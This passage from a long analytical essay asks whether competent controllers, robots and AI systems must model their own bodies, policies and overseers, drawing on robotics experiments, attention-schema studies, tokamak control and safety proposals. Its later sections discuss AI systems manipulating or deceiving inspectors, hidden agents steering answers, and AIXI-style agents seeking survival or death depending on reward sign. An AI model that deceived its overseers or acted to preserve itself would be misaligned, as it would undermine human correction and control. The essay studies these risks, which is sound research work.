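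The recovered model would include information about developers and overseers only if they were part of the state. Even then, the theorem would not cover what matters most about them, which is that they can switch the agent off for good. It assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, because the either-or goals require the agent to return for repeated attempts. A robot cannot return once it has been switched off for good or its arm has been damaged beyond repair, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a general agent to encode the chance that an action leads to either outcome.

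Nayebi's results for partly hidden worlds do not rely on this assumption, and one of his examples contains states that the agent can never leave. An agent whose tasks included bets on irreversible events could therefore have to keep information about those events.

### A motor that may be weak

One of Nayebi's corollaries concerns hidden *regimes*, conditions that the agent cannot see directly but that change which bet is right. He mentions bodies only in passing, when he compares the variables that track these regimes to emotions. Applying the corollary to a faulty motor is an inference that his paper does not make, but it comes closer than any other argument considered so far to proving that a competent robot needs a body model.

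Suppose a warehouse robot's lifting motor is equally likely to be sound or weak, and stays that way for a whole shift. The robot lifts a full crate nine times in ten with a sound motor and one time in ten with a weak one. Before each lift, it must signal whether the lift will succeed, so that a worker can come if it won't. Early in the shift, the robot lifts a test weight, which rises quickly if the motor is sound and slowly if it is weak. By the afternoon, its sensors show the same full crate in front of the gripper whether the motor is sound or weak.

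If the robot's memory is in the same state whichever way the test weight rose, its signals are right half the time, and its regret is 0.44. To keep its average regret near 0.05, the robot needs a memory that nearly always differs between the two cases. The information it must retain about its motor is a body model. Wentworth's argument led to a similar conclusion about a bent forearm, but only for a robot that makes the best possible decisions with the smallest possible memory. This argument applies to a robot that makes good but imperfect decisions and has plenty of memory.

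However, the model can be as small as one bit, and the robot need not use it to predict anything, because the bit could just switch the robot between two tables of responses. The bit must affect the robot's choices, which a recoverable model does not have to do.

Several changes to the example would remove the need for it:

- If a gauge displayed the motor's condition all day, the robot could read it before each lift, as Brooks would have advised.
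- If every crate were so light that even a weak motor could lift it, the same signal would be right in both cases.
- If the robot could simply try each lift and call for help after a failure, feedback would replace the forecast. The integrator on the elbow coped with a weak motor in this way, because it never had to commit itself in advance.

If a motor's strength never changed, the robot would not need to store it in memory either. The strength could be built into the policy, and an observer might infer its effects from the robot's choices.

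As in Wentworth's argument, the same reasoning extends to facts about the robot's own policy or its overseers only if its tasks include confident bets that would reverse if those facts were different. Bets on a crate's weight, for example, don't meet this condition, because the weight doesn't depend on who trained the robot.

### Only what the tasks test

The range of an agent's tasks therefore determines how much the theorems show it must represent. Nayebi notes that no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between states when the difference doesn't affect any of its goals. A general household robot has so many goals that it would have to represent much of its surroundings and much of its body. An agent restricted to one domain would have to represent less. For example, a system that only arranges the wiring on computer chips may need to distinguish layouts that will overheat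 from those that won't. But the theorems don't show that it must represent a body or a supervisor, because it has no limbs and who supervises it doesn't affect how good a layout is.

Even a narrow field can contain tasks that depend on the system itself. Suppose the wiring system must decide whether to attempt a difficult layout or pass it to a slower but more reliable program. The right decision depends on the wiring system's own chance of success. If that chance varied between versions of the system in a way that could not be predicted from the layout, the system would need information about its own performance to achieve low regret. It would not need that information if its tasks did not include this decision.

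These results set only a minimum for what an agent's world model contains. An agent trained on text that describes AI systems and their developers could learn about both, even if none of its tasks required it to.

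## Trained controllers with and without self-models

The theorems set a minimum on what a competent agent must represent. Engineers can test whether self-modelling helps by building one controller with a self-model and another without, and comparing their performance. Researchers often look for a self-model by training a separate network to read some fact about the body from the controller's activity, but this can succeed even if the controller never uses the fact, so a performance comparison is still needed. Most work on self-modelling robots doesn't include one, because its aim is to show how a robot can acquire a body model. Some of the most direct comparisons come from work on a theory about attention.

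### Robots that work out their own shape

In 2006 engineers at Cornell University built a four-legged robot that had to discover how its own parts were connected. It had eight motorised joints and sensors for the tilt of its body. The robot made a random movement and recorded how it tilted. A program then searched for 15 simulated bodies that would have tilted in much the same way. For the robot's next movement, it chose the one for which these candidates' predicted tilts differed most. After 16 rounds, the program used the most accurate candidate to find a way of walking forward in simulation, which the real robot then tried.

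The engineers ran the modelling 30 times, and the robot found the right arrangement of limbs in 13 runs. Two other versions, which used the same number of movements and a similar amount of computing but moved at random, succeeded in 7 and 8 runs. The engineers then removed the lower part of one leg. The full method's estimates of the damaged leg's length, which was actually 9.7 cm, were off by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 cm for the random versions. With a revised model, the robot found a new gait and kept moving forward.

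All three versions had a body model, so the comparison shows only that a robot learns its shape faster if it chooses informative movements. The engineers based their case for having a model at all on earlier machines, which had recovered from damage by trying out movements physically. By their estimate, that approach took hundreds or thousands of trials. On this evidence, a robot could recover without a self-model, but with one it did most of its trial and error in simulation, where a fall does no damage.

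Later robots learned their shape from cameras. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) describes a robot that learned what space its body would fill at any set of joint angles and could detect a broken motor. It needed five calibrated depth cameras, but the robot in Hu, Lin and Lipson's *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023) needed only one ordinary camera.

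Their robot arm had four joints and moved through combinations of joint angles in steps of 9 degrees while the camera took pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. A neural network received the joint angles and a point in space, and predicted whether the arm filled that point and whether the camera could see it there. Combining these predictions along each line of sight gives a predicted silhouette of the arm. Training on 10,000 pictures reduced the difference between the predicted and real silhouettes. The network was not given the lengths of the links, but its design included the formulas for how the first two joints rotate the arm, so it started with some information about the body.

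Hu and colleagues then used the network to plan movements. A program adjusted the joint angles until the network predicted that the tip of the arm would be at the target, and only then moved the real arm. The robot traced a spiral this way, and it avoided obstacles by rejecting any position in which its predicted body overlapped one. The controller therefore uses the network as a model of the robot's body. When the researchers replaced one link with a bent one, the predicted silhouettes no longer matched the camera's pictures, which revealed the damage. Further training on new pictures made them match again.

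Hu and colleagues compared the network with two simple ways of predicting what the camera would see. One picked a training picture at random, and the other picked the training picture with the most similar joint angles. The network predicted the pictures better than either. But neither alternative controlled an arm, so the experiment did not test how well a controller without a body model would trace the spiral.

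### From commands to movements

Knowing the shape of a body at given joint angles is enough only if the robot has joints with angles to measure. A soft robot may bend anywhere, and may have no internal sensors. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Diverse Robots by Inferring Jacobian Fields with Deep Networks*, therefore trained a network to predict, from a single picture, how each visible or hidden point of a robot would move after a small change in the commands. They write this as

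δx = J(x, I) δu,

where δu is the change in the commands, δx is the resulting movement of the point x, I is the picture, and J is a table of numbers that the network produces for that point. If one motor moves a fingertip 3 mm per unit of command and another moves it 1 mm in the opposite direction, these figures appear in J.

The training data came from 12 cameras that recorded each robot carrying out random commands for two to three hours. After training, the robot needed only one camera. About 12 times a second, a program compared the positions of points on the robot with their target positions and used the network to search for a command that would move the points to their targets. The network provides a body-state estimate because it reconstructs the robot's current shape from the camera image. It also provides a body model because it predicts the effects of commands the robot has not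 tried.

One method worked on four very different machines. A commercial hand with 16 joints opened and closed its fingers with errors of less than 3 degrees per joint and less than 4 mm at each fingertip. A $270 hobby arm, whose motors have a lot of play, drew shapes in the air with an average error below 6 mm. The hardest test used a soft platform that moves like a wrist. Li and colleagues glued a rod to the platform and hung 350 g of weights from it, which tilted the platform even at rest. Without retraining, the platform still completed a complicated rotation and ended 7.3 mm from its goal.

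Feedback probably explains much of the performance in that test, since the network had learned the platform's responses without the weights. Like the integrator on the elbow with its weakened motor, a controller that keeps measuring its error can cope with a changed body, so an inaccurate body model may be good enough if it gets the direction of movement right. The results show that a robot can learn a usable body model without an engineer's help, but not how much accuracy the model added, because Li and colleagues report no controller that had the same camera but lacked the learned model. An outside camera also may not show whether a walking robot's foot is touching the ground, and feedback cannot remove that limit.

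### A good picture and a bad reach

Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, compared a learned body model with one that engineers had supplied. A real six-jointed arm learned the position and direction of each joint's axis from joint readings and from an outside camera that tracked a marker on the end of the arm. Across 15 positions, the learned model predicted where the end of the arm would be with a median error of 6.4 mm. The engineers' calibrated model was off by 11.7 mm.

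The advantage was less clear when the arm had to reach for targets. The learned model produced usable joint angles for 14 of the 15 targets and the engineers' model for 12. But on the 12 targets that both could handle, the learned model missed by a median of 6.0 mm and the engineers' model by 4.8 mm. That difference may mean little with so few targets and a single arm. Feedback from the marker then cut the learned model's median error over its 14 targets from 6.2 to 4.3 mm, about as much as a better model might have. Both controllers had body models, so the experiment tests whether the model should be learned or supplied by engineers.

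A second comparison by Chen and Tan suggests that a self-model should be judged only by performance. They gave a simulated seven-jointed arm two body models that differed only in the axes of the joints. One set of axes came from fitting pictures of the robot, and the other from measured movements of its gripper. The two models produced almost equally good pictures, and which one scored slightly better depended on whether the background was white or black. Yet the model fitted to pictures mislocated the gripper by 34 mm on average, compared with 2.5 mm for the model based on movements.

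Pictures can hide such errors because some movements barely change the image. If a smooth cylinder turns about its long axis, it looks almost the same on camera, although anything attached off-centre at the far end swings round. The planning program's own check didn't expose the fault either. With either model, the program found joint angles that put the *predicted* gripper within about 0.03 mm of the target, but the simulated arm then missed by 7.6 mm with the picture-based axes and 2.3 mm with the others.

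Whether this matters depends on the task. In 50 trials of picking up an object, carrying it and putting it down, both models kept the error within the permitted limit every time, although the average placement error was 19 mm with the worse model and 3 mm with the better one. A simulated four-legged robot travelled a shorter distance and tilted further with the worse model at all 16 combinations of ground friction and motor strength that Chen and Tan tried.

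### One policy for many bodies

Many walking robots have no explicit model of this kind. Engineers train their policies in simulation by trial and error, and the usual difficulty is that the real robot differs from the simulated one. One remedy, called *domain randomisation*, is to vary the simulated body. Each training run uses a random payload, motor strength and ground friction, so the policy has to cope with a range of conditions.

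A policy trained on one body can have the properties of that body built into it. A policy trained on many has a choice between a compromise that suits them all and some way of finding out which body it has. The gripper on its rail, without any delay, shows the difference. Suppose that

x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t),

where x is the distance from the target, u is the command and b is the strength of the motor, which stays the same during a run but can be anything from 0.5 to 3. The best compromise of the form u = −gx has g = 4/7. With the weakest motor the gripper's position then runs 10, 7.1, 5.1, 3.6. With the strongest it overshoots to the other side each time, and the distance shrinks at the same rate.

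A controller that remembers its last command can do much better. After the first move it can compare how far the gripper went with what it ordered, and send

u(1) = −x(1)·u(0) / [x(1) − x(0)].

Whatever the motor's strength, the gripper reaches the target on the second move. The controller could not do this from the present position alone, even though the sensor measures it perfectly. Zhu makes the general point that if an agent doesn't know its environment's rules, its history remains useful even when it can see the whole state, because past changes reveal those rules.

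This quick inference is also fragile. If someone knocks the weak gripper 2 cm away from the target during its first move, the gripper ends up 9.1 cm from the target. The rule then estimates the motor's strength as 0.15 because the movement was so short, and the resulting correction sends the gripper 21 cm past the target. The compromise rule would have brought it to within 6.5 cm. A wrong estimate of its own body can therefore leave a controller worse off than no estimate. A single knock would have less effect on a controller that drew on a longer history.

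A well-known application to walking robots is Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Ashish Kumar and colleagues published in 2021. They first trained a policy in simulation and gave it a short code computed from the true payload, motor strength, friction and similar properties. Because a real robot has no access to those properties, they trained a second network, the adaptation module, to estimate the code from the robot's recent states and actions. The real robot used this estimate and handled difficult conditions better with the module than without it.

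Removing the module from a finished system is a harsh test, because the policy has learned to rely on the code. A fairer comparison is with a policy trained without the code, which had to learn a compromise over the same range of bodies. Kumar and colleagues also made this comparison in simulation, and the adaptive policy did better. The code therefore helped, as remembering the last command helped the gripper, but the policy trained without it could still walk.

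The gripper's rule contains no separate quantity for the motor's strength, but an engineer could recover the strength it implies by feeding it a made-up history and dividing the distance to the target by the next command. The rule therefore has a recoverable body model, which changes with experience, but not a used model, because no part of it predicts where the gripper will go.

The code in Rapid Motor Adaptation falls between the two. It is a distinct internal quantity that affects what the robot does, so an engineer could change the robot's commands by overwriting it with the code for a weak motor. But the adaptation module learns to estimate the code rather than predict the robot's next position, and the policy computes commands directly from the code. Like the value stored in the elbow's integrator, the code need not distinguish a heavy load from a weak motor if the same response suits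 both.

To make these inferences, the network needs its recent actions as well as its recent states, because a leg that barely moved might be weak or might have received only a small command. The network therefore uses a command record even when there is no delay. This training does not require a policy model, since the module receives the actions themselves.

### A spotlight that the agent has to steer

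Unlike a robot's arm, attention is part of the process that chooses actions, since it determines which signals the rest of the controller can use. If the controller also directs its attention, one part of the controller is the plant that another part controls. *Illusionism Big and Small* accordingly describes attention as a "virtual appendage" that moves around and grasps objects in its own way. A model of attention would be a model of the controller's own workings, unlike any of the body models above.

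Graziano and Webb call the brain's supposed model of attention the *attention schema*. *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (Wilterson and Graziano, 2021) tests whether such a model helps by training a small network to play a game of catch on a grid of 10 by 10 pixels. A ball, shown as one black pixel, falls from the top row to the bottom in ten steps, first diagonally and then straight down, and the agent moves a paddle to catch it. The ball is hard to see because each of the other pixels also turns black at random half the time, except inside a square of 3 by 3 pixels, the spotlight of attention.

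The spotlight starts on the ball, and the agent then steers it one pixel per step in any of eight directions. The agent gains half a point for each step the spotlight covers the ball and loses half a point for each step it doesn't. It also gains two points for catching the ball and loses two for missing it.

The attention schema is a second grid of the same size, on which a black square shows where the spotlight is. It contains nothing about the ball. With this grid, the agent's tracking score rose to about 3.5 out of 5 after 150,000 training games, which means the spotlight covered the ball on about 8.5 of the ten steps. The catching score rose to about 0.8 out of 2, or about seven catches in ten games. Wilterson and Graziano trained five agents from different random starting points, and the results varied very little.

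They then removed the schema in two ways. When they blanked the second grid after training, performance fell sharply. This is weak evidence about whether an agent needs a schema, since cutting off any input a trained network relies on will hurt its performance. In the more informative experiment, they kept the second grid blank from the start of training, so that the agent could learn another solution. Its tracking score reached only about 0.4, equivalent to covering the ball on 5.4 of the ten steps.

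The effect is large and the comparison is the right one, but what it demonstrates depends on what other information the agent could have used. Wilterson and Graziano anticipate the objection that the agent without a schema lacked the necessary information, and reply that the main picture already shows where the spotlight is, because the spotlight is the one clear patch in a noisy field. That is true in principle, but the patch is hard to find. Even when the ball is at the centre of the spotlight, a single picture contains, on average, two or three other squares of the same size with no more than one black pixel. The agent kept all the pictures from the current game in memory, so it could have narrowed down the possibilities by tracking the patch from step to step, but it would have had to learn how.

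The agent's memory held pictures but not its own commands. The spotlight moved exactly as the agent ordered, except at the edge of the grid, so its starting position and the agent's moves were enough to work out where it was. A record of commands would therefore have supplied almost everything that the second grid did. The experiment compares an agent that receives the state of its attention directly with one that has to recover it from a noisy picture. It doesn't compare an attention schema with other ways of keeping track, such as the record of pending commands that the gripper used when its link was slow.

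### When the schema stops being useful

Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, asked whether an agent without a built-in schema would develop one. They used nearly the same game and kept the second grid, but the black square on it no longer followed the spotlight. The agent could move the square separately, and no reward depended directly on the square's position. They also removed the agent's memory of earlier pictures, so the square became one of the few places where the agent could keep information from one step to the next.

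With the square, the agent tracked the ball almost perfectly, scoring 3.74 out of 4, and caught it in about 93% of games. An agent trained without the second grid scored −0.39 for tracking and caught the ball in about 29%. When Piefke and colleagues moved the square at random, the first agent's catches fell to about half, which shows that it had learned to use the square.

They then trained a separate network to guess the spotlight's position, out of 64 possibilities. It was right 60% of the time from the main picture alone and 81% from the picture and the square together, so the square carried information about the agent's attention that the picture lacked. But no fixed rule translated the position of one into that of the other, and Piefke and colleagues describe the square as giving hints. For comparison, they trained another agent with an exact copy of the spotlight's position, as in the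 original experiment, and it did no better, with a tracking score of 3.73.

How much the square helped the agent depended on the noise level. Disrupting the square did the most harm at the original level, where each pixel is black half the time. Without noise, the ball is visible everywhere and the agent hardly needs to know where its spotlight is. When noise turns every pixel outside the spotlight black, the spotlight appears as a pale area on black, so the agent can see its position directly. Moving the square at random made little difference to the score at that level.

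Yet even at the highest noise level, the separate network could still decode information about the spotlight from the square, and could do so better than from a square that moved at random. The performance test shows that the agent could do almost as well without an attention schema, although an observer who relied on the decoding would conclude that it was using one.

Piefke and colleagues say that a larger network, or one with a memory, might find its spotlight without help. Their agent had no memory, which makes the square look more necessary than it would be in a better-equipped agent. But the agent in the original experiment had a memory of past pictures and still learned poorly without a schema. Neither group tested much larger networks or much longer training without a schema, so it is unknown how far the deficit would shrink.

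### Weaker results and other uses

The benefit was much smaller when a different group used more complicated attention and several agents at once. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) gave each agent the kind of attention that language models use, in which a network computes how much weight to place on each part of its input. A second network learned to predict what the attention mechanism would pass on, and could switch off some of the weights. This second network is closer to a model that the agent uses than the black square on a grid was, because it learns from its own prediction errors.

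The agents had to cooperate, avoiding wandering ghosts in one game and cleaning a maze in another. Liu and colleagues compared the attention schema with four alternatives. One had no second network, and the other three had a second network of the same kind that worked before attention, after it or alongside it. They report that the schema did best, but describe its advantages as "marginal" and their results as preliminary. A variant that also fed the predictions into the agent's policy did about as well. Since three of the alternatives had a similar extra network, an agent with extra memory and processing but no model of its attention may get most of the schema's benefit in these games.

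Liu and colleagues also tested a second claim of the theory, that a model of one's own attention helps in predicting other agents. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), from Graziano's laboratory, pursued the same claim. Agents with a schema were more accurate at classifying what other agents were attending to, and their own attention became easier for others to classify. Pairs of agents that had to predict each other to paint a scene together also did better with schemas. The researchers ruled out the explanation that the schema helped merely by making the network more complex. An agent working alone would not gain these benefits, so they neither strengthen nor weaken the original argument from control.

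### From "helps" to "is required"

Wilterson and Graziano begin their paper by saying that engineers now accept, as a general principle, that any good controller needs a model of what it controls. Liu and colleagues cite Conant and Ashby and give the same reason for expecting a schema to help. The thermostat and integrator examples showed that the theorems do not support so strong a principle if "model" means something the controller uses to make predictions. Any evidence that controlling attention requires such a model therefore has to come from the experiments themselves.

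Wilterson and Graziano conclude that a schema makes attention drastically easier to control, which fits their results for a small network with three layers of 200 neurons. They concede that their agent might have learned without a schema given more training, and that a network with more neurons or layers might have too. They explicitly decline to infer that all agents would fail as theirs did. Piefke and colleagues narrow the claim further by showing that partial information about attention can work as well as a full copy, and that the agent hardly needs even this when its input already reveals where its attention is.

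Experiments on people do not settle whether controlling attention requires a model of it. Wilterson and Graziano review experiments in which a stimulus draws people's attention although they are not aware of seeing it. People then cannot deliberately hold their attention on the stimulus, or suppress it when the stimulus is a distraction. According to the attention schema theory, awareness of a stimulus indicates that the brain has a model of attending to it, so people without the model should fail in these ways. But this link between awareness and the model is the theory's most disputed part. Someone who rejected it could accept all the experiments and conclude only that people need to be aware of a thing to control their attention to it. Even with the link, the experiments would show how human brains control attention, and a differently built controller might do it another way.

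The schema covers only a small part of the controller. The second grid in the game of catch showed the agent where its spotlight currently was, which is the attentional counterpart of a body-state estimate. Wilterson and Graziano suggest that the agent must also have learned, implicitly in its connections, how the spotlight moves and what happens when it leaves the ball, which would be the counterpart of a body model. Neither the grid nor this implicit knowledge is a policy model, because neither predicts which command the agent will choose.

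## AI designs meant to lack a self-model

An agent that steers its own attention benefits from information about where that attention is. Researchers who want to build AI systems without a self-model rarely object to such information. They mainly want to exclude a system's model of its own policy and its knowledge that it is an AI.

### Four proposals

The most literal proposal is *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019), which describes an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. It would learn a model of the world by predicting hidden parts of a huge body of data, such as the whole internet. Byrnes calls the system self-unaware if that model does not single out the system, any part of it or any of its effects as special. If the system runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, its model may include news stories about an AI project on that supercomputer, but nothing in the model marks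 the project as "me". Byrnes proposes keeping data about the program's own operation out of the world model, perhaps with a formal check that the two never mix. Users would ask for the most likely course of events in which somebody cures cancer, and find the cure in the answer. He expected this design to remove the dangers of manipulation, deception and self-preservation.

One reader replied that such systems would probably build self-models anyway, because it is easier to predict the world if you know that you affect it. Another pointed out that evolution has no self-model but still seems to preserve and extend itself. About two weeks later, Byrnes backed away from the idea in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019). He wrote that cutting off a system's information about itself might make its world model worse, since a record of how it came to believe something seems useful. He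 now thought an oracle could be safe without being self-unaware, if its training data were fixed in advance and people asked only about worlds without advanced AI. In a later note, he says he is no longer excited about this direction.

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant worry about AI systems that model people. If a system that designs a city's transit network has learned what people approve of, its design may look good to inspectors without being good. The inspectors' approval is better evidence when the system has no model of people. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a system with an accurate model of human psychology is close to one that manipulates humans, and that a programming error could do more harm in a system that represents what people value. They propose specifying tasks without reference to people and training systems in, for example, computer-generated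 worlds instead of on human text and video. They admit that this is hard, because even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them.

STEM AI, which Evan Hubinger described in 2020, applies this idea to research. Developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it represents nothing else. Without a model of humans, it should be much less able to trick them. Hubinger doubted that the restriction would be enough, because the model might build other models that did represent the outside world. A system that must not represent humans also cannot help with research on making AI safe for them.

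*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed proposal, the Scientist AI. One part proposes explanations for a body of data, and the other uses them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. Three features are meant to ensure that the system has no lasting goals and no built-in "situational awareness", meaning information about its own place in the world. Its training objective depends on fixed data and never on the effects of its answers on the world. It keeps no memory from one question to the next. Users leave the AI out of their questions, or stipulate that its answer will have no effect, for instance because someone deletes the answer at once.

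Bengio and colleagues worry that a hidden agent inside the system could shape its answers to steer events. They expect a preference for simple theories to help prevent this. Each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability, so ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely before any evidence came in.

All of these proposals allow a body model. An engineering problem for STEM AI could describe a robot's arm in full, and a Scientist AI could calculate how far a given current would move the elbow. Byrnes and Bengio mainly want to exclude a system's knowledge that it is an AI and anything it could use to plan around its own future behaviour. Kumar, Garrabrant and Hubinger exclude the part of that knowledge that concerns the system's developers and overseers.

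However, two of the designs could also rule out a command record. Byrnes counts an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent as self-aware because its model treats its own actions as special. The Scientist AI has no memory in which to record its outputs. A user could include recent commands in each new question, but Bengio and colleagues warn that feeding the system its own outputs and new observations can turn it into an agent. Byrnes limited his proposal to oracles because he thought a self-unaware agent would immediately start to model itself.

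Bengio and colleagues suggest a different safeguard for systems that have to act. Developers can train an agent on limited data for one task, such as driving a car, and restrict its actions to that domain. Some risk remains, but it may be small enough for people to operate the agent safely. A real example makes it easier to judge whether such an agent would still acquire a fuller self-model.

### A controller for fusion plasma

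A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas, away from the walls. Physicists hope to use tokamaks to generate energy by nuclear fusion. To control the plasma's shape, engineers traditionally calculated the currents in the magnetic coils beforehand and then added several feedback controllers, usually with a program that estimated the shape in real time.

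In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced all of this with one neural network on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The network received 34 measurements of magnetic flux, 38 of the local magnetic field and 19 of the currents in the coils. It also received the difference between two of those currents, and the control targets for that moment. It set the voltages for 19 coils ten thousand times a second. It had to finish each calculation within 50 microseconds, so it had only about 266,000 adjustable parameters, which is tiny by present standards.

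The network learned in a simulator, usually in one to three days, with 5,000 copies of the simulation running in parallel. It then controlled the real machine without further training. In a basic test, its typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma's current and 0.75 cm in its shape, within reasonable targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm. Other versions produced more unusual shapes, and one kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for a fifth of a second.

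If the coils and their power supplies count as the controller's body, the network must encode a good deal about it. Its weights have to reflect how each coil affects the plasma, or it could not choose 19 voltages that work together. They also reflect a hardware fault. When the current in a coil changes direction, the power supply can get stuck at zero if the requested voltage is too low. Degrave and colleagues penalised currents near zero in the simulator, and the network learned to raise the voltage at the changeover without needing a separate component to represent the fault.

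The network has no memory, so it cannot keep a record of its past commands. It can manage without one partly because a coil's current builds up from the voltages applied to it, so the measured current already contains information about past commands. The delays are also short enough for immediate feedback to work. In the hardest test of stability, the plasma's vertical drift had a growth rate of 1.4 kHz, so an uncorrected displacement grew by about 15% between commands. In the earlier one-variable model of an unstable gripper, a fixed gain can stabilise growth of 15% per step with a delay of up to six steps. A plasma has many more variables, so this is only a rough guide. The simulator included fixed delays in the sensors and power supplies, and training fitted the network's responses to them.

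During training, a second network did have a memory. This *critic* estimated how much reward would follow from each command, and received the last command as one of its inputs. When Degrave and colleagues replaced it with a critic that had no memory, the controller learned much less well. It still learned less well when the memoryless critic was almost five times as large as the original. Information about the recent past therefore helped the controller to learn, although the comparison does not separate the effect of past commands from that of past measurements.

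Later work has kept the basic idea. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) continued the work on TCV, and *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) extended the approach to a larger American tokamak, again training in a simulator. *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a Chinese machine. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) treats the task as a decision problem with hidden states and interprets both its own method and deep reinforcement learning as approximate solutions. Its controller shaped plasmas precisely on TCV, and a single network handled many shapes in simulation.

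### What a value estimate reveals about future choices

The critic contained a trace of a policy model. It estimated the quantity

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + 0.99 r₁ + 0.99² r₂ + …],

where s is the present situation, a is the command under consideration, and r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. E stands for the average over everything that might happen if the current policy chose all the later commands. After 100 steps, or 10 milliseconds, a reward still counts for 37% of its full value. The estimate therefore depends on what the controller will do for some time to come.

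For example, if a robot is approaching a fork where the left path gives 10 points and the right path gives none, a value of 9 implies that it will go left nine times in ten. A standard textbook exercise by Sutton and Barto shows how this can affect behaviour. An agent has to walk past a cliff, and sometimes takes a random step. If it learns values under its own policy, those values take its future random steps into account, and it keeps well away from the edge. If it learns values assuming that every later step will be the best one, it walks along the edge and sometimes falls off.

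A value estimate is a poor policy model because it mixes the agent's choices with the world's responses. If both paths gave a reward of 10 points, the value would be 10 whichever way the robot was going to turn. The critic also never ran on the tokamak, since engineers deployed only the policy network. But many other agents choose actions by comparing learned values, so they still carry some information about their own future choices when deployed. Excluding every trace of a policy model would mean excluding these agents too, even those built for tasks as simple as balancing a pole.

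### Changing the controller's task

The plasma controller works with a fixed model of its body and no record of its commands. Small changes to its task would make it useful for the controller to have more information about itself, but each change would call for only certain kinds.

The first change is to let the equipment age. If one power supply gradually weakens until it delivers 80 volts when the controller orders 100, the network will detect the plasma's drift and respond, but a controller without memory may leave a lasting error. Degrave and colleagues observed such errors in some quantities even with sound equipment. They suggested giving the policy a memory, but warned that it might then fit the simulator too closely. An integrator could remove a constant error, as it did at the robot's elbow. For a fast manoeuvre, it would be better to infer the supply's strength from past commands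 and their effects, as the gripper did with its motor, and order 125 volts to get 100. To do this, the controller needs a record of its commands and a body model it can update.

If two identical controllers share the plasma and each tries to cancel a displacement of 10 mm, their combined correction moves the plasma to −10 mm, then back to 10 mm, and so on indefinitely. The designer can fix this by halving both corrections, so neither controller needs a model of itself. A policy model also doesn't help much if the second controller follows a schedule that the first can read. TCV's control program already contained a table of future targets that could serve as such a schedule.

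A policy model becomes useful if the controllers have to anticipate each other without such a schedule. The heating controller might increase the heating only if it predicts that the coil controller will hold the plasma steady over the next 10 milliseconds. The best coil voltages at that moment may depend on whether the heating is about to increase. To predict the heating, the coil controller would need to predict its own later commands, or at least the heating controller's prediction of them.

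Finally, the controller's own computer could become part of the plant, for example if the controller could slow its processor to save power. Halving the processor's speed would make the controller's 50-microsecond calculation take 100 microseconds and miss its deadline, so information about how the speed affects the controller's delays would be useful. Adding this information extends the body model to the computer, but the model need not include anything about who built the computer or why.

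If the controller could also cut the computer's power, it would have to avoid doing so while the plasma needed control, but it might not have to represent the computer as its own. In the simulator, Degrave and colleagues ended a run and imposed a large penalty when the controller entered a forbidden state. If they penalized use of the power switch in the same way, the network could learn to leave it alone, as it learned to avoid currents near zero. This fixed habit would fail if engineers moved the program to another computer with a different switch. The controller would then need information about which machine was running it.

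Knowledge of developers and overseers would become useful to the controller only if the setup were changed further, so that the operators' decisions depended on its behaviour and affected its training reward. In the original work, each simulated run lasted at most one second, so knowing whether an engineer might replace the controller the following week could not have improved its score.

### A capable agent with no place for itself

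A theoretical agent called AIXI shows how far competence can go without this last kind of information. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 as an ideal agent that could learn to act well in any environment a computer program can describe. In simplified form, it chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) R(π, q).

The sum runs over every program q that fits the agent's experience so far. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment, with length ℓ(q) in bits, and R(π, q) is the total future reward that policy π would earn if that hypothesis were true. Shorter programs get more weight, as simpler theories do in the Scientist AI.

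AIXI has a policy model, because it calculates what it would do at every later step. But each program q, its model of the environment, only receives actions and returns observations and rewards. None of these programs can contain the machine that calculates the actions, because no program can compute AIXI's choices exactly. A reader of Byrnes's first post used this argument to explain why a related ideal predictor cannot contain itself. AIXI thus has full information about its policy but does not represent itself as a physical thing that carries the policy out.

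Critics object that a robot running an approximation of AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer. All its hypotheses describe worlds that keep receiving its actions, so none of them describes the end of the process that chooses those actions. It also could not learn from the mistake, because the anvil would destroy the computer that does the learning.

One reply is that some hypotheses predict no further reward after the anvil falls, and that the robot could learn to favour them from minor damage or from information about other computers. In 2016, Martin, Everitt and Hutter gave a more formal reply. They proposed that when some of AIXI's programs stop producing output, the missing probability can be read as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. In their analysis, death is equivalent to zero reward forever. An agent whose rewards are all positive therefore tries to survive, while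 one whose rewards are all negative seeks death, even if the two sets of rewards differ only by a constant. The agent also becomes more confident of surviving with every step it survives. So AIXI can represent its own death in a limited way, but whether it avoids death depends on its designers' arbitrary choice of positive or negative rewards.

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue in their work on *embedded agency* that real agents need a different theory. They compare a person playing a video game, who acts on the game from outside, with an agent that is part of the world it acts on. The embedded agent is smaller than its world, so it has to rely on an incomplete model. A complete one would have to include the agent and the model itself. The agent can also alter or damage itself, so its designers cannot assume that a boundary protects its calculations.

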